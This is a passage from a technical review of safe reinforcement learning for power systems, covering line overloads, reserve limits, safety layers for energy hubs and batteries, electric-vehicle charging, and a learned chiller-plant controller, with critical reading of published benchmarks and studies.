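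The two safety mechanisms may also conflict. If the adaptive weight responds only to the cost of corrected actions, successful corrections keep that cost near zero and nothing raises the weight. If it responds to the cost of the actions before correction, it continues to push the policy towards safety. The paper doesn't specify which cost it averages.

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) call a limit soft when only a Lagrangian method or a penalty enforces it, because neither can guarantee compliance. Their example is a voltage controller trained with a summed-excess cost and a Lagrangian weight. They also note that some safe learning methods enforce limits poorly early in training, so they need to start in a simulator. Learning on real equipment is rare and mostly limited to low-risk settings such as buildings.

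Other recent results mostly concern control after training. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a large language model to improve the stored examples from which a grid-switching policy learns. Without intervention, between 1.5% and 4.3% of voltages were outside the limits, depending on the month, and the new controller kept this share below 0.5%. Training with a constraint doesn't always help afterwards. When the *PowerZooJax* (2026) benchmark narrowed the voltage band in testing, a Lagrangian policy had 9% fewer violating steps than no control, while the same algorithm without the constraint had 44% fewer.

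## Line overloads and reserve shortfalls in transmission grids

The transmission grid carries power at high voltage from large power stations to the distribution grids. Besides voltage, its operator has to watch how much power each line carries, how much spare generating capacity is running, and the grid's frequency.

### How one breach leads to another

Current heats a line, and a hot line sags towards the ground. Each line therefore has a *thermal rating*, the most power it can carry continuously without overheating. Heating takes time, so a short overload may do no harm. Su and colleagues accept that designers can sometimes treat line capacity as a cumulative limit, but add that most power system limits must hold at every instant.

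A *reserve margin* is spare capacity on generators that are already running. Many power stations take hours to start, so operators keep more capacity running than demand requires. With a demand of 4,000 MW and a margin of 5%, the running generators must be able to produce 4,200 MW.

*Frequency* is how many times per second the current alternates, nominally 50 or 60. It falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Operators generally keep it within a tenth of a hertz of the nominal value, according to Tabas's *Data-Driven Constrained Control for Power Systems* (2024).

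Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, bring 240 MW to a city, so each carries 80 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 120 MW each. If protective equipment then disconnects one of these, the last line carries 240 MW and soon fails too. If local generators don't have enough reserve to replace the lost 240 MW, the frequency falls and automatic relays start disconnecting customers.

Voltage problems can spread in a similar way. On 28 April 2025, voltage in the Spanish grid rose so high that generators disconnected. This raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators, and most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for hours. A cost that counts buses outside their voltage band would have been the same in the first minutes of that event as in a harmless excursion affecting the same number of buses.

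### Scheduling 54 generators for a day

*PowerZooJax*, the benchmark that appeared at the end of the previous section, includes a task in which a policy runs a simulated transmission grid for 24 hours. The grid is a standard test network with 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 generators. Demand follows British records, after subtracting wind and solar output. Each of the day's 48 half-hour steps works like this:

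1. The policy outputs 108 numbers, two per generator. One requests that the generator be on or off, and the other expresses a preference for how much it should produce.
2. The simulator overrides requests that would switch a generator too soon after its last change, and limits how fast each generator's output can rise or fall.
3. An optimisation program chooses the cheapest outputs that meet demand within the line ratings. The policy's preferences enter as adjustments to each generator's price.
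4. The simulator calculates the operating cost, which covers fuel, start-ups and the expense of keeping generators on. The reward is the negative of this figure.

The task has two safety costs, both in megawatts. The thermal cost is the total amount by which lines exceed their ratings. The reserve cost is the amount by which spare capacity falls short of a margin of 5% of demand. With a demand of 4,000 MW and 4,100 MW of running capacity, the reserve cost is 100 MW. With only 3,900 MW running, it is 300 MW, and 100 MW of demand has no supply. Counting the steps with a shortfall would not distinguish these two cases.

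The program in step 3 already includes the line ratings, so an overload means it failed to find generator outputs that kept the lines within their ratings. Such outputs may not have existed for the generators that were on. The solver also stops after 200 rounds, so it may sometimes have missed a solution.

### Two constraint forms and a budget of zero

*PowerZooJax* uses two of the constraint forms from the first section. It evaluates policies on the transmission task by requiring zero probability of violation, so a policy passes only if both safety costs are zero at every step. However, it trains the PPO-Lagrangian policy with an expected-cost budget of zero for each cost.

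With a budget of zero, the two forms are equivalent. Neither cost can be negative, so the expected total can be zero only if the cost is zero at every step that could occur. But the Lagrangian method doesn't enforce zero cost at each step. It only adjusts the weight on each cost, which rises with every further violation and, with a budget of zero, can never fall.

Training lasts 20 million steps, or about 1,140 years of grid operation. The benchmark runs entirely on a graphics processor, and training plain PPO takes under nine minutes.

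### What the policies cost and how often they fail

The table compares four ways of running the grid. Plain PPO receives only the operating cost as its reward and has no information about the safety costs. "Cheapest first" switches on generators in order of price until they cover demand plus 5%, ignoring line ratings. The last two columns show stress tests, one with every line rating cut to 85% and one with demand 15% higher.

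| Policy | Operating cost per day | Reserve shortfall | Line overload | Overload, lower ratings | Overload, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58M | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest first | £2.89M | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | £4.34M | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

PPO saves money by running the grid unsafely, and in periodic tests during training, its violations became more frequent as its operating cost fell. Operating the grid with PPO-Lagrangian costs more than twice as much. The extra cost is about £135,000 for each overloaded half-hour avoided, but this spending also removes the reserve shortfalls. Keeping every generator on avoids more overloads than PPO-Lagrangian, at an extra cost of about £710,000 for each further half-hour avoided.

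The percentages are shares of the 12,000 half-hour steps tested for each learning method (five trained policies, each run on 50 test days). PPO-Lagrangian's 5.9% is about 710 steps, or an average of nearly an hour and a half of overload per day. An operator would want to know whether these steps all fell on 15 of the 250 test days or were spread across every day, but the percentage would be the same in both cases.

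PPO-Lagrangian therefore fails the benchmark's zero-violation test, as does every other policy in the table. Even with every generator on, 3.5% of steps have an overload, so it isn't clear that any policy could pass.

The remaining overloads are small, however. PPO's thermal cost averages 248 per day and PPO-Lagrangian's averages 1.76. If these figures are in megawatts, as the definition implies, the overloads in an overloaded step total about 14.5 MW on average under PPO and 0.6 MW under PPO-Lagrangian. The Lagrangian method thus cut the number of overloaded steps to a sixth, but the total overload to less than a hundredth. One would expect this from a magnitude cost, since removing a half-megawatt overload barely lowers it. An operator might tolerate such an overload for a while, but an overload of any size fails the zero-violation test.

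When the line ratings fall to 85%, PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rises to more than 2.5 times its usual level, while its operating cost stays at £3.50M. It probably ran much the same generators as before instead of adapting to the tighter limits. It performs better under higher demand, when its overload rate is close to the all-on policy's and its operating cost is about a fifth lower.

The comparison doesn't include PPO with a fixed penalty, so it can't show that the adaptive weight was necessary. PPO-Lagrangian also used a learning rate one sixth of PPO's, which may account for some of the difference between them. Both policies receive a perfect forecast of demand for the next two hours, which no real operator has.

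More importantly, the simulator never disconnects an overloaded line. The network stays the same all day, so the simulator could show the first failure in the three-line example but not the second or third. Its half-hour steps are also far too long to show changes in frequency, which can happen within seconds.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, a policy reduces or postpones electricity use on a small distribution network to cut power losses. As in the voltage test in the previous section, the unconstrained policy was safer. Plain PPO had about one fiftieth as many voltage violations as PPO-Lagrangian and also saved more power. Using less electricity probably reduces losses and corrects low voltages at the same time, so the reward alone was enough to make the policy safe. In the transmission task, by contrast, switching off generators saves money but removes reserve, so the reward pushes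 the policy towards violations.

### Replacing hard limits with shares

An operator can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's *topology*, the way its parts are connected. Opening a line, or moving its end to a different connection point in a substation, sends power along other paths without burning extra fuel. But a large grid has tens of thousands of possible changes, so finding a good one is hard.

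*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (March 2026) starts from hard limits on line currents and bus voltages at every step and then gives them up for training. The reason is that a hard limit tells the learner only whether an action was acceptable, with no indication of which unacceptable actions were nearly good enough. The study replaces the limits with a graded cost:

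**cost = 0.9 × share of buses outside the voltage band + 0.1 × share of lines above their rating**

Like the share of buses in the five-bus example, this gives the learner some direction, but the change loses a lot of information and protection:

- The requirement no longer applies at each step, only to the accumulated cost.
- The size of an overload disappears. A line at 143% of its rating counts the same as one at 101%, and bringing it down from 143% to 105% earns nothing. The cost is a count of yes-or-no signals, so it still moves in jumps.
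- A disconnected line carries no power and so can't be overloaded. An action that disconnects an overloaded line therefore lowers the line's part of the cost, even if it leaves the grid weaker.
- Voltages and lines become interchangeable. On a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, one bus outside its band costs 0.0076 and one overloaded line costs 0.0005, so the learner would accept 14 overloaded lines to fix one voltage.

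The study's summary measure of safety reverses these weights, with 0.9 for overloads and 0.1 for voltages. One of the two sets of weights may be a misprint. If not, the study trained the policy with most of the weight on voltages but evaluated it with most of the weight on overloads.

The penalty meant to make the policy safe has a similar problem. It applies only when a neural network's estimate of future safety costs exceeds a tolerated level. The study sets that level at 1, but the network's output is always between 0 and 1, so with the published settings the penalty would never apply. The results don't show whether it did. Adding this safety mechanism to an earlier method slightly increased overloads on a 36-bus grid, from 1.4% of steps to 1.5%, and reduced them on the 118-bus grid, from 0.8% to 0.5%. The study attributes the difference to the larger number of possible actions on the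 bigger grid.

### A low overload rate before a collapse

In the topology study's tests, a step counts as overloaded if any line is above its rating, which is stricter than the share used in training. By this measure, the full method had an overload in 0.4% of steps on the 118-bus grid, compared with 1.0% for an unconstrained algorithm.

The full method had an overload rate of only 0.4%, but an episode ends when the simulated grid collapses, and its runs lasted an average of 357 five-minute steps, or about 30 hours. The shortest maximum episode length the study lists is 864 steps, or three days, so fewer than half of the runs can have reached the end. The average run therefore had about one and a half overloaded steps, usually followed by a blackout. The unconstrained algorithm lasted less than eight hours.

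A low overload rate means little without the survival time, because a grid collapse, which is far worse than an overload, ends the count and adds nothing to the rate. On the 36-bus grid, a method that simulates a few corrective actions and picks the best had the lowest overload rate, at 0.45% compared with 0.82% for the full method, but it kept the grid running only half as long.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for topology control and for adjusting generator output, puts some of these failures into the cost itself. It defines two sets of constraints. The first has a cost of 1 when generation falls short of demand and another 1 when part of the grid becomes an electrical island, cut off from the rest. The second adds up overloads and disconnections over all lines:

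**cost = sum over lines of (overload + disconnection)**

The second cost still counts a line after it overloads and disconnects, which closes the loophole in the topology study's cost. The first cost is an indicator cost, so it ignores the size of a shortfall, but it records the outcome that operators most want to avoid. A thermal cost records only a warning of that outcome.

MARL2Grid-TR (2026) extends this benchmark to several controllers that share a grid. According to *PowerZooJax*, training and testing MARL2Grid-TR's standard methods took about 120,000 hours of processor time, or nearly 14 years on a single processor core. Runs this long make it hard to repeat training often enough to tell whether one method is safer than another or the difference is due to chance.

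### A penalty compared with a policy that is safe by construction

The methods described so far discourage violations but can't rule them out. Tabas compares penalizing violations with restricting the policy to safe actions, on a much smaller grid and with much shorter intervals between decisions. The simulated grid has nine buses, three conventional generators, three uncontrolled loads and three controllable devices such as batteries. The policy adjusts the power of the controllable devices every 0.05 seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady.

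The limits apply to both frequency and *rotor angle*, which is how far a generator's rotor has moved ahead of or behind its normal position. If the rotors drift too far apart, the generators can fall out of sync. The published comparison shows the angle, which must stay within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

The first policy is an ordinary neural network with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Tabas adjusted the weight of the penalty by hand. The second policy works in three stages:

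1. Before training, an optimisation program finds a region of states within the limits and a simple linear controller that can keep the grid inside it. This must hold for every disturbance up to an assumed maximum size.
2. At each step, the policy calculates the set of actions that would keep the next state in that region, whatever the disturbance.
3. A neural network outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts them into an action from the safe set.

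If a battery's safe actions range from −2 to 6 MW and the linear controller would choose 1 MW, a network output of 0 gives 1 MW, 1 gives 6 MW and −1 gives −2 MW. An output of 0.5 gives 3.5 MW, halfway between 1 and 6. Every output corresponds to a safe action, so the network's choice never has to be blocked or replaced. The algorithm can also account for the formula when it adjusts the network, which avoids the mismatch between proposed and executed actions that arises with safety filters.

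The penalised policy broke the angle limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then broke it again in a later test. The policy that was safe by construction stayed within the limit throughout training and in a test with the same starting conditions and disturbances. Tabas explains that training covers only a limited number of disturbances, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour under new ones.

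This example comes from one training run and one test, so it doesn't show how often a penalised policy fails, but it does show that an absence of violations at the end of training can be misleading. The proof that the safe policy avoids violations assumes that the grid behaves like the linear model and that disturbances stay within their bounds. Tabas can treat errors in the model as extra disturbances, but larger disturbances shrink the region in which the grid is provably safe.

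The safe policy also had a lower total control cost, measured by deviations and control effort, than the linear controller, so the guarantee didn't prevent it from improving through learning. However, the method would be difficult to apply to the 118-bus task because it needs continuous actions, and that task includes 54 on/off generator decisions.

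## Energy hubs, batteries and vehicle charging with limits known in advance

The policy that was safe by construction on the nine-bus grid needed a model of how the whole grid changes over time. Many limits at a single site can be checked with much less information. For example, a program can use a battery's current charge and simple arithmetic to check whether charging at 5 kW will overfill it before the site carries out the action.

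### Limits that fit in an equation

Four limits of this kind come up again and again:

- A battery's stored energy must stay between a minimum and a maximum. After each step it equals the energy stored before, plus what went in times the charging efficiency, minus what came out divided by the discharging efficiency.
- The heat from all machines and stores must equal the heat demand, and the same goes for electricity.
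- Charging and other loads, minus solar output, must not exceed the transformer's rating.
- An electric car must hold the agreed charge when it leaves.

By contrast, engineers can only predict how warm a room will be an hour after a chiller's setting changes. The next section covers this problem.

The departure limit applies when the car leaves, but a designer can turn it into a check at every step by requiring that the energy still needed not exceed the charger's power times the time left. A car that needs 20 kWh from an 11 kW charger must start charging at least 1 hour and 49 minutes before it leaves.

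Even when each of these checks passes on its own, the limits can't always be met together. *Improving EV Aggregators' Workplace Charging* (Eland, 2025) simulates a company car park with 11 kW chargers behind a 90 kW transformer. If ten cars leave at the same time and their charging is put off until the last moment, they need 110 kW, so either the transformer is overloaded or some cars leave without enough charge. The check therefore has to cover the future charging needs of all the cars together.

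### Replace the action or ask again

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated energy hub, a site that produces, converts and stores heat and electricity. The hub had a wind turbine, solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a battery, a hot-water store and a gas-fired combined heat and power unit. Every 15 minutes, the policy chose settings for everything except the wind turbine and solar panels.

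The researchers built the machines' minimum and maximum outputs into the range of possible actions, and the simulated grid connection could absorb or supply any amount of electricity. Only the heat balance still had to be checked, so they used past data to model how much heat each machine delivers at a given setting.

Their first method, SafeFallback, worked like this:

1. The policy proposed settings.
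2. The program calculated the total heat. If it matched demand within a tolerance, the settings went ahead.
3. Otherwise, a fixed rule took over. The combined unit covered as much of the demand as it could, and the boiler supplied the rest. If demand was below the combined unit's minimum of 500 kW, the boiler supplied everything.
4. The algorithm stored the rule's action with its reward. It also stored the rejected action, with the same next state and the same reward minus 1.

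The second record in step 4 is partly fictional, because the rejected action never ran. In the voltage study with a software operator, a simulator predicted what a rejected action would have done. SafeFallback recorded the rejected action as if it had led to the same state as the rule's action, with a slightly worse reward. The penalty was small compared with the average reward of about −7.5 per step.

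The second method, GiveSafe, took new proposals from the policy until one passed the check, instead of using a fallback rule. For each failed proposal, the algorithm recorded a penalty of up to 50 and left the site's state unchanged.

### The nearest allowed action

A third approach is an *optimisation layer*, which the researchers took from an earlier method called OptLayer. It is a safety filter that always picks the nearest allowed action:

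**minimise ½ × (distance from the proposed action)², subject to every limit**

Suppose a battery has room for 2 kWh and the policy proposes charging at 5 kW for one hour. Ignoring losses, the highest allowed charging power is 2 kW. The optimisation layer reduces the power to 2 kW, the allowed value closest to 5 kW. SafeFallback would apply its fixed rule, perhaps leaving the battery idle. GiveSafe would request new actions from the policy until one is allowed, for example rejecting 4 kW and then accepting 1.5 kW. If only 93.5% of the energy reaches the battery, the limit rises to 2 / 0.935 = 2.14 kW.

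With several machines, the allowed action nearest to the policy's proposal may be a poor choice. Suppose heat demand is 1,000 kW and the policy proposes 600 kW from the boiler and 700 kW from the heat pump. If the layer measures distance in kilowatts, it takes 150 kW off each. If it measures each change as a share of the machine's capacity (2,000 kW for the boiler and 1,000 kW for the heat pump), it takes 240 kW off the boiler and 60 kW off the heat pump. Neither correction accounts for gas and electricity prices that hour.

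Early in training, when proposals are close to random, the corrected actions are therefore safe but wasteful. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas in a method called OptLayerPolicy. It used the nearest allowed action unless the distance from the proposal to that action exceeded a threshold, in which case it used the fallback rule. In the battery example, the distance formula gives ½ × 3² = 4.5 for a proposal of 5 kW and ½ × 1² = 0.5 for a proposal of 3 kW. With a threshold of 2, the method would replace the 5 kW proposal with the fallback rule's action and reduce the 3 kW proposal to 2 kW.

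### Ten simulated years of learning

The 2023 study compared the methods before training and after ten simulated years. Utility combines energy expense with the mismatch between heat supply and demand, and is given as a percentage of the unconstrained learner's utility after training. The mismatch is given as a share of total heat demand. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Utility before | Utility after | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
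|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.7% | 100% | 146.0% | 22.3% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Optimisation layer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Layer with fallback rule | 92.4% | 103.2% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Layer with fallback rule and refined equations | 92.2% | 104.9% | 7.2% | 6.5% |

The fallback rule raised the optimisation layer's starting utility from 86.1% to 92.4%. After training, the version with refined equations reached 104.9%, compared with 103.4% for the plain layer.

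But the rule without learning scored 97.2%, better than any learning method at the start. Ten years of learning improved on it by less than 8 percentage points, and the version with refined equations needed about 17 months to permanently overtake the plain optimisation layer. An operator who already has a decent rule might reasonably question whether adding learning is worth the effort.

A utility above 100% also doesn't necessarily mean lower bills. If heat demand varied over a range of 2 MW, the smaller mismatch would account for nearly all of the plain layer's gain over the unconstrained learner. Refining the equations raised utility further but did not shrink the mismatch, so this gain must have another source. It could be lower spending on energy or fewer penalties for rejected actions, which also count in the published reward formula.

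### When the equations are wrong

If the battery in the example really has room for only 1.5 kWh, the corrected action of 2 kW still overfills it by 0.5 kWh, but the program records a successful correction.

In 2022, Ceusters and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate equations by replacing their models of the heat pump and heat store with simpler linear ones. SafeFallback's starting utility fell from 94.6% to 92.9%, and its mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. They suggested tightening the tolerance to compensate for such errors.

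The "hard" heat balance of 2022 allowed a mismatch of 15% of demand, a generous tolerance that the researchers chose to keep the computation manageable. SafeFallback's mismatch rose from 7.0% before training to 10.1% after it, because producing too little heat saves money and the learner used some of the tolerance. The mismatch never exceeded 15%, which the researchers take as proof that the limit held throughout training. But they measured the mismatch over a whole week, which can't show that each 15-minute step stayed within the limit.

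The 2023 study replaced the tolerance with more accurate equations. Each constraint became the sum of a written formula and a correction that a neural network learned from operating data. If the formula predicts 800 kW from the heat pump but the records show 770 kW in similar conditions, the network learns to subtract 30 kW. The researchers retrained the networks weekly in the first month and monthly after that. Over two years, the average error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of the heat pump's range and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the heat store.

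However, the refined equations did not make the site safer. The final mismatch was 6.5% with them and 6.2% without them. Ceusters and colleagues explain that because heat costs money, the learner pushes the site to the edge of what the equations allow and so exploits any remaining error. Cruder equations wrongly reject more actions, which makes the learner more cautious. A mismatch of about 5% also comes from the simulation, which leaves out the fast controllers a real site would have, so better equations could remove little of the total.

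### What a corrected learner learns

In the battery example, proposals of 3, 4 and 5 kW all end up as 2 kW and produce the same result. A learner trained only on the result gets no signal that favors proposing 2 kW, so it may never learn where the limit is. The penalty of 1 for a rejected action, which the 2023 study kept, provides that signal, but it is the same for 2.1 kW as for 5 kW, so it doesn't indicate which way to move.

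Neither study by Ceusters and colleagues reports how the trained policies behaved with the correction switched off, so it is unclear how much the policies had learned about the limits. For an energy hub this hardly matters, provided the correction stays on and its equations stay accurate. On an ordinary laptop in 2022, a simulated step with the optimisation layer took at most 6.4 seconds before training and 0.4 seconds afterwards, well within the 15-minute step.

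It matters a lot when there is no time to correct anything. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, train a policy to control large batteries when attackers force generators to cut their output. The policy decides in 0.21 milliseconds, while solving the full optimisation problem takes about 800 times as long. They call a learner's reliance on corrections *projection dependence* and try to prevent it by withdrawing the correction gradually:

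**action = β × proposed action + (1 − β) × nearest allowed action**

The number β starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first 100,000 training steps. The remaining 100,000 steps have no correction. Meanwhile, a Lagrangian method penalises the policy when its own proposed actions break limits, so that it learns to stay within them before the correction disappears.

In the battery example, the action is 2 kW at the first step. At step 25,000, β is 0.25, so the same 5 kW proposal becomes 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75 kW, which overfills the battery by 0.75 kWh. At step 50,000, it becomes 3.5 kW. A blended action is safe only if the policy's proposals improve at least as fast as the correction is phased out.

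This contradicts the claim by Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues that the method ensures safety throughout training. They don't report how many violations occurred during training, but they do report that the finished policy satisfied every constraint in 500 test scenarios, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The scenarios are a weak test of the battery limits, though. Each battery holds 1,000 MWh, starts 90% full and delivers at most 30 to 80 MW, depending on the battery, so even the most powerful could discharge at full power for about 11 hours. Blending is reasonable in a simulator but would be a bad idea on a real site.

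Hou (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Distribution Networks Operation*, still enforces the limits after training, but chooses the allowed action that the trained neural network rates highest instead of the nearest allowed action. To find it, the method rewrites the network as an optimisation problem that a solver can combine with the limits. The choice therefore takes account of reward as well as safety. Hou claims zero violations when the finished policy runs, though this again depends on the equations being right.

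### A battery that may charge only from the sun

*A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling* (Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of correction on a year of data from an Italian transport hub. The policy sets the charging or discharging of a simulated 10 MWh battery every hour. The battery must stay within its capacity, charge only from surplus solar power, and discharge no more than the site still needs.

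The capacity limits depend only on the battery's current charge. The other two limits depend on solar output and demand in the coming hour, which the controller has to forecast. The table gives violations both as a share of all hours and as a share of the hours in which the controller tried to use the battery.

| Method | All hours | Active hours |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty method (P3O) | 16.96% | 79.33% |
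| Conventional controller with forecasts | 4.50% | 25.16% |
| Nearest allowed action | 5.20% | 31.39% |
| Replacement by zero | 1.26% | 10.33% |
| Replacement by zero, plus a bonus for safe actions | 1.55% | 6.47% |

Choosing the nearest allowed action led to about four times as many violations as leaving the battery idle, probably because the nearest action is exactly at the forecast limit. If the forecast surplus is 3 MWh and the policy proposes charging 5, the correction gives 3, and a real surplus of 2.8 causes a violation, while leaving the battery idle is safe whatever the weather. The solar forecasts were wrong by 0.85 MWh on average, and over 80% of the corrected policies' violations came from charging with more than the solar surplus. None of these policies broke the battery's capacity limits.

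The policy seems to learn something from the bonus that it doesn't learn from replacement alone. The bonus cut the violation rate in active hours from 10.33% to 6.47%, although the rate over all hours rose slightly. Dividing the rate over all hours by the rate in active hours shows that the battery was active in about 24% of hours with the bonus and 12% without it. The rate in active hours is the fairer comparison because a battery that is rarely active has fewer chances to break a rule.

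P3O's result may be weak evidence about penalty methods. Unless the published settings contain a misprint, the weight on violations fell to a tenth of its value each time the policy exceeded its budget, when it should have risen.

During testing, Ghione and colleagues also set to zero any action that would have broken a limit, to imitate the protective equipment on a real site. The rates therefore count attempted violations. Most of these would have been harmless, since charging a battery from the grid breaks the study's rule but doesn't damage anything.

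### Cars that must leave full

In Eland's car park, the simulator prevents the policy from overcharging a car's battery or drawing power from one at or below 50% charge. The transformer's rating and the battery level required at departure are enforced only through costs, so the policy can violate them.

The reward also conflicts with the departure limit. It counts revenue from discharging cars minus the price of charging them, so a policy can increase its profit by letting cars leave with less charge. Eland acknowledges this and warns that such a policy may not suit a real operator, whose customers would pay for the electricity. Every driver also wants a full battery, but a car that stays for the minimum two hours can take in at most 22 kWh. If it needs more, it counts as a violation whatever the policy does.

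The constrained algorithm came close to the best possible schedule, which a solver calculated with full knowledge of the day, when the transformer had spare capacity. It did worse when more fixed loads and a tighter power limit made overloads possible. The transformer's load and a car's charge at departure both follow from simple equations, so a designer could have enforced the transformer's rating at every step by scaling back the chargers, and left the policy to decide which cars should wait.

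## Chiller plants in two working buildings

The temperature of a building's chilled water fifteen minutes from now is harder to calculate than the load on a car park's transformer, which is a sum of known numbers. It depends on the weather, on how many people are inside, and on machines whose performance changes with age. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live experiments in which a learning controller had to keep both its own commands and quantities like water temperature within limits.

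DeepMind and Google ran the experiments with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. One site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The results are dated, since one of the experiments ran from July to November 2021, but the paper is unusually detailed about how people set limits on real equipment.

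### The plant and its five-minute cycle

In a large building, pumps send cold water to units that cool the air, and the water comes back warmer. A *chiller*, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat from this water into a second loop of water. Cooling towers outdoors then release the heat by evaporation.

Trane's existing controller follows fixed rules about which machines to run and which *setpoints* to give them. A setpoint is a target, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, that the machine's own controls try to hold. The learned controller, BCOOLER, chose the setpoints instead but left the machines' own controls in place. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements and sent 12 values, including chiller temperatures and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes.

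This gives 288 decisions a day. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, which would take 95 years at this pace. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER learned from the plants' own data and retrained every day.

### 59 limits on commands and 24 on readings

A limit on actions restricts the commands the controller sends. For example, the setpoint of one chiller may not exceed 42°F (5.6°C). A program can check each command against these limits before sending it, so it can guarantee that all 59 hold. The building's control system then runs its own safety checks and may still change the command.

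A limit on observations applies to future sensor readings. For example, the supply water temperature must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) at any reading in the coming period. This temperature depends on the setpoints, the weather and the number of people in the building, so the controller can only predict whether the limit will hold. The building managers tolerated a small amount of violation of these 24 limits.

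BCOOLER applies its limits at every step, to the worst reading in the period. It has no accumulated cost or budget. Its weak point is its predictions. With 24 limits and 288 decisions a day, the actions it carries out rely on 6,912 predictions, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about seven wrong predictions a day.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

Most policies in the earlier sections are neural networks that output an action. BCOOLER instead searches through possible actions:

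1. It builds combinations of the 12 values and drops those that break a limit on actions. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, most of them close to the previous action. Without these limits, even a coarse grid would have about 10 million.
2. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each candidate, along with the worst value of each limited reading. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.
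3. For each reading, BCOOLER calculates the mean of the ten predictions and their standard deviation, or *spread*. It discards a candidate unless **mean worst reading + 1 × spread ≤ limit**. For a lower limit, it subtracts the spread instead.
4. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest sum of mean power and spread. In 5% of decisions it explores, choosing at random among the remaining candidates but favouring those whose power use is low after *subtracting* the spread.

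The following table uses invented temperatures and power figures to show one decision with a limit of 45°F on the supply water.

| Candidate | Worst reading, mean + spread (°F) | Power, mean + spread (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 + 0.3 = 44.3 | 410 + 5 = 415 | Allowed |
| B | 44.6 + 0.2 = 44.8 | 396 + 6 = 402 | Chosen |
| C | 44.7 + 0.6 = 45.3 | 385 + 10 = 395 | Discarded |
| D | 45.2 + 0.1 = 45.3 | 380 + 4 = 384 | Discarded |
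| E | 44.3 + 0.4 = 44.7 | 392 + 15 = 407 | Allowed |

Candidate C has a mean below the limit, but it is ruled out because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. E has the lowest mean power of the remaining three, but B has a lower total when the spread is added. An exploratory step subtracts the spread instead, so E would be more likely to be chosen than B (392 − 15 is less than 396 − 6).

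The spread measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. If none of the networks was trained on heatwave data, they may all make the same error, so a margin of one spread doesn't correspond to any known probability of staying within the limit. The search increases the risk of a violation because it looks for the cheapest of 100,000 candidates, and the cheapest ones often lie close to a limit, where a small error is enough to cross it.

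A more serious early fault was that the networks' predictions often did not depend on the candidate action. The old controller had sent many of the same settings repeatedly, so a network could fit the controller's records well using only the weather and the load. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter either accepts them all or rejects them all.

The team found the fault by testing the networks on questions with known answers, such as how energy use changes if the plant runs one chiller instead of two at low load. Ordinary measures of accuracy hadn't revealed it. To fix the fault, they restricted the inputs to each prediction and trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

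### Why the team gave up penalty weights

To use a penalty, the managers would have had to say how much energy a violation is worth for each of the 24 readings. For example, they would have had to decide whether water that is 1°F too warm for five minutes is as bad as wasting 10 kWh or 100 kWh. Luo and colleagues found such values very hard to obtain, and knew that no method could guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits. They settled for a filter that keeps the readings within their limits if its predictions are right, and added manual corrections where the filter was not enough.

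A Lagrangian method would not have needed these values, but it would have had to learn from violations in occupied buildings, at only 288 steps a day.

### Limits that managers could recognise but not list

A facility manager can look at a situation and say whether something is wrong. Listing every possible wrong situation in advance, in a form that a program can use, is much harder, and the managers at these sites had never had to do it. Before the experiments, the team worked with them and Trane to draw up a list. Some of the rules were complicated. One temperature t₁ had to satisfy:

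**t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂) / (h₂ − l₂))))**

The formula starts with a value that falls steadily from l₁ to h₁ as another quantity, o₁, rises from l₂ to h₂. It then adds 3 degrees and caps the result at h₃ to give the limit. In an invented example, o₁ is the outdoor temperature, the starting value falls from 48°F to 42°F as o₁ rises from 60°F to 80°F, and the cap is 50°F. The limit is then 50°F on a 60°F day, 48°F at 70°F and 45°F at 80°F, so hotter days require colder water.

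Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together, as with the car park in the previous section. This happened in the live experiments, where the filtering sometimes left no candidates. BCOOLER then handed control back to the old controller, and the team worked out with Trane which limits conflicted.

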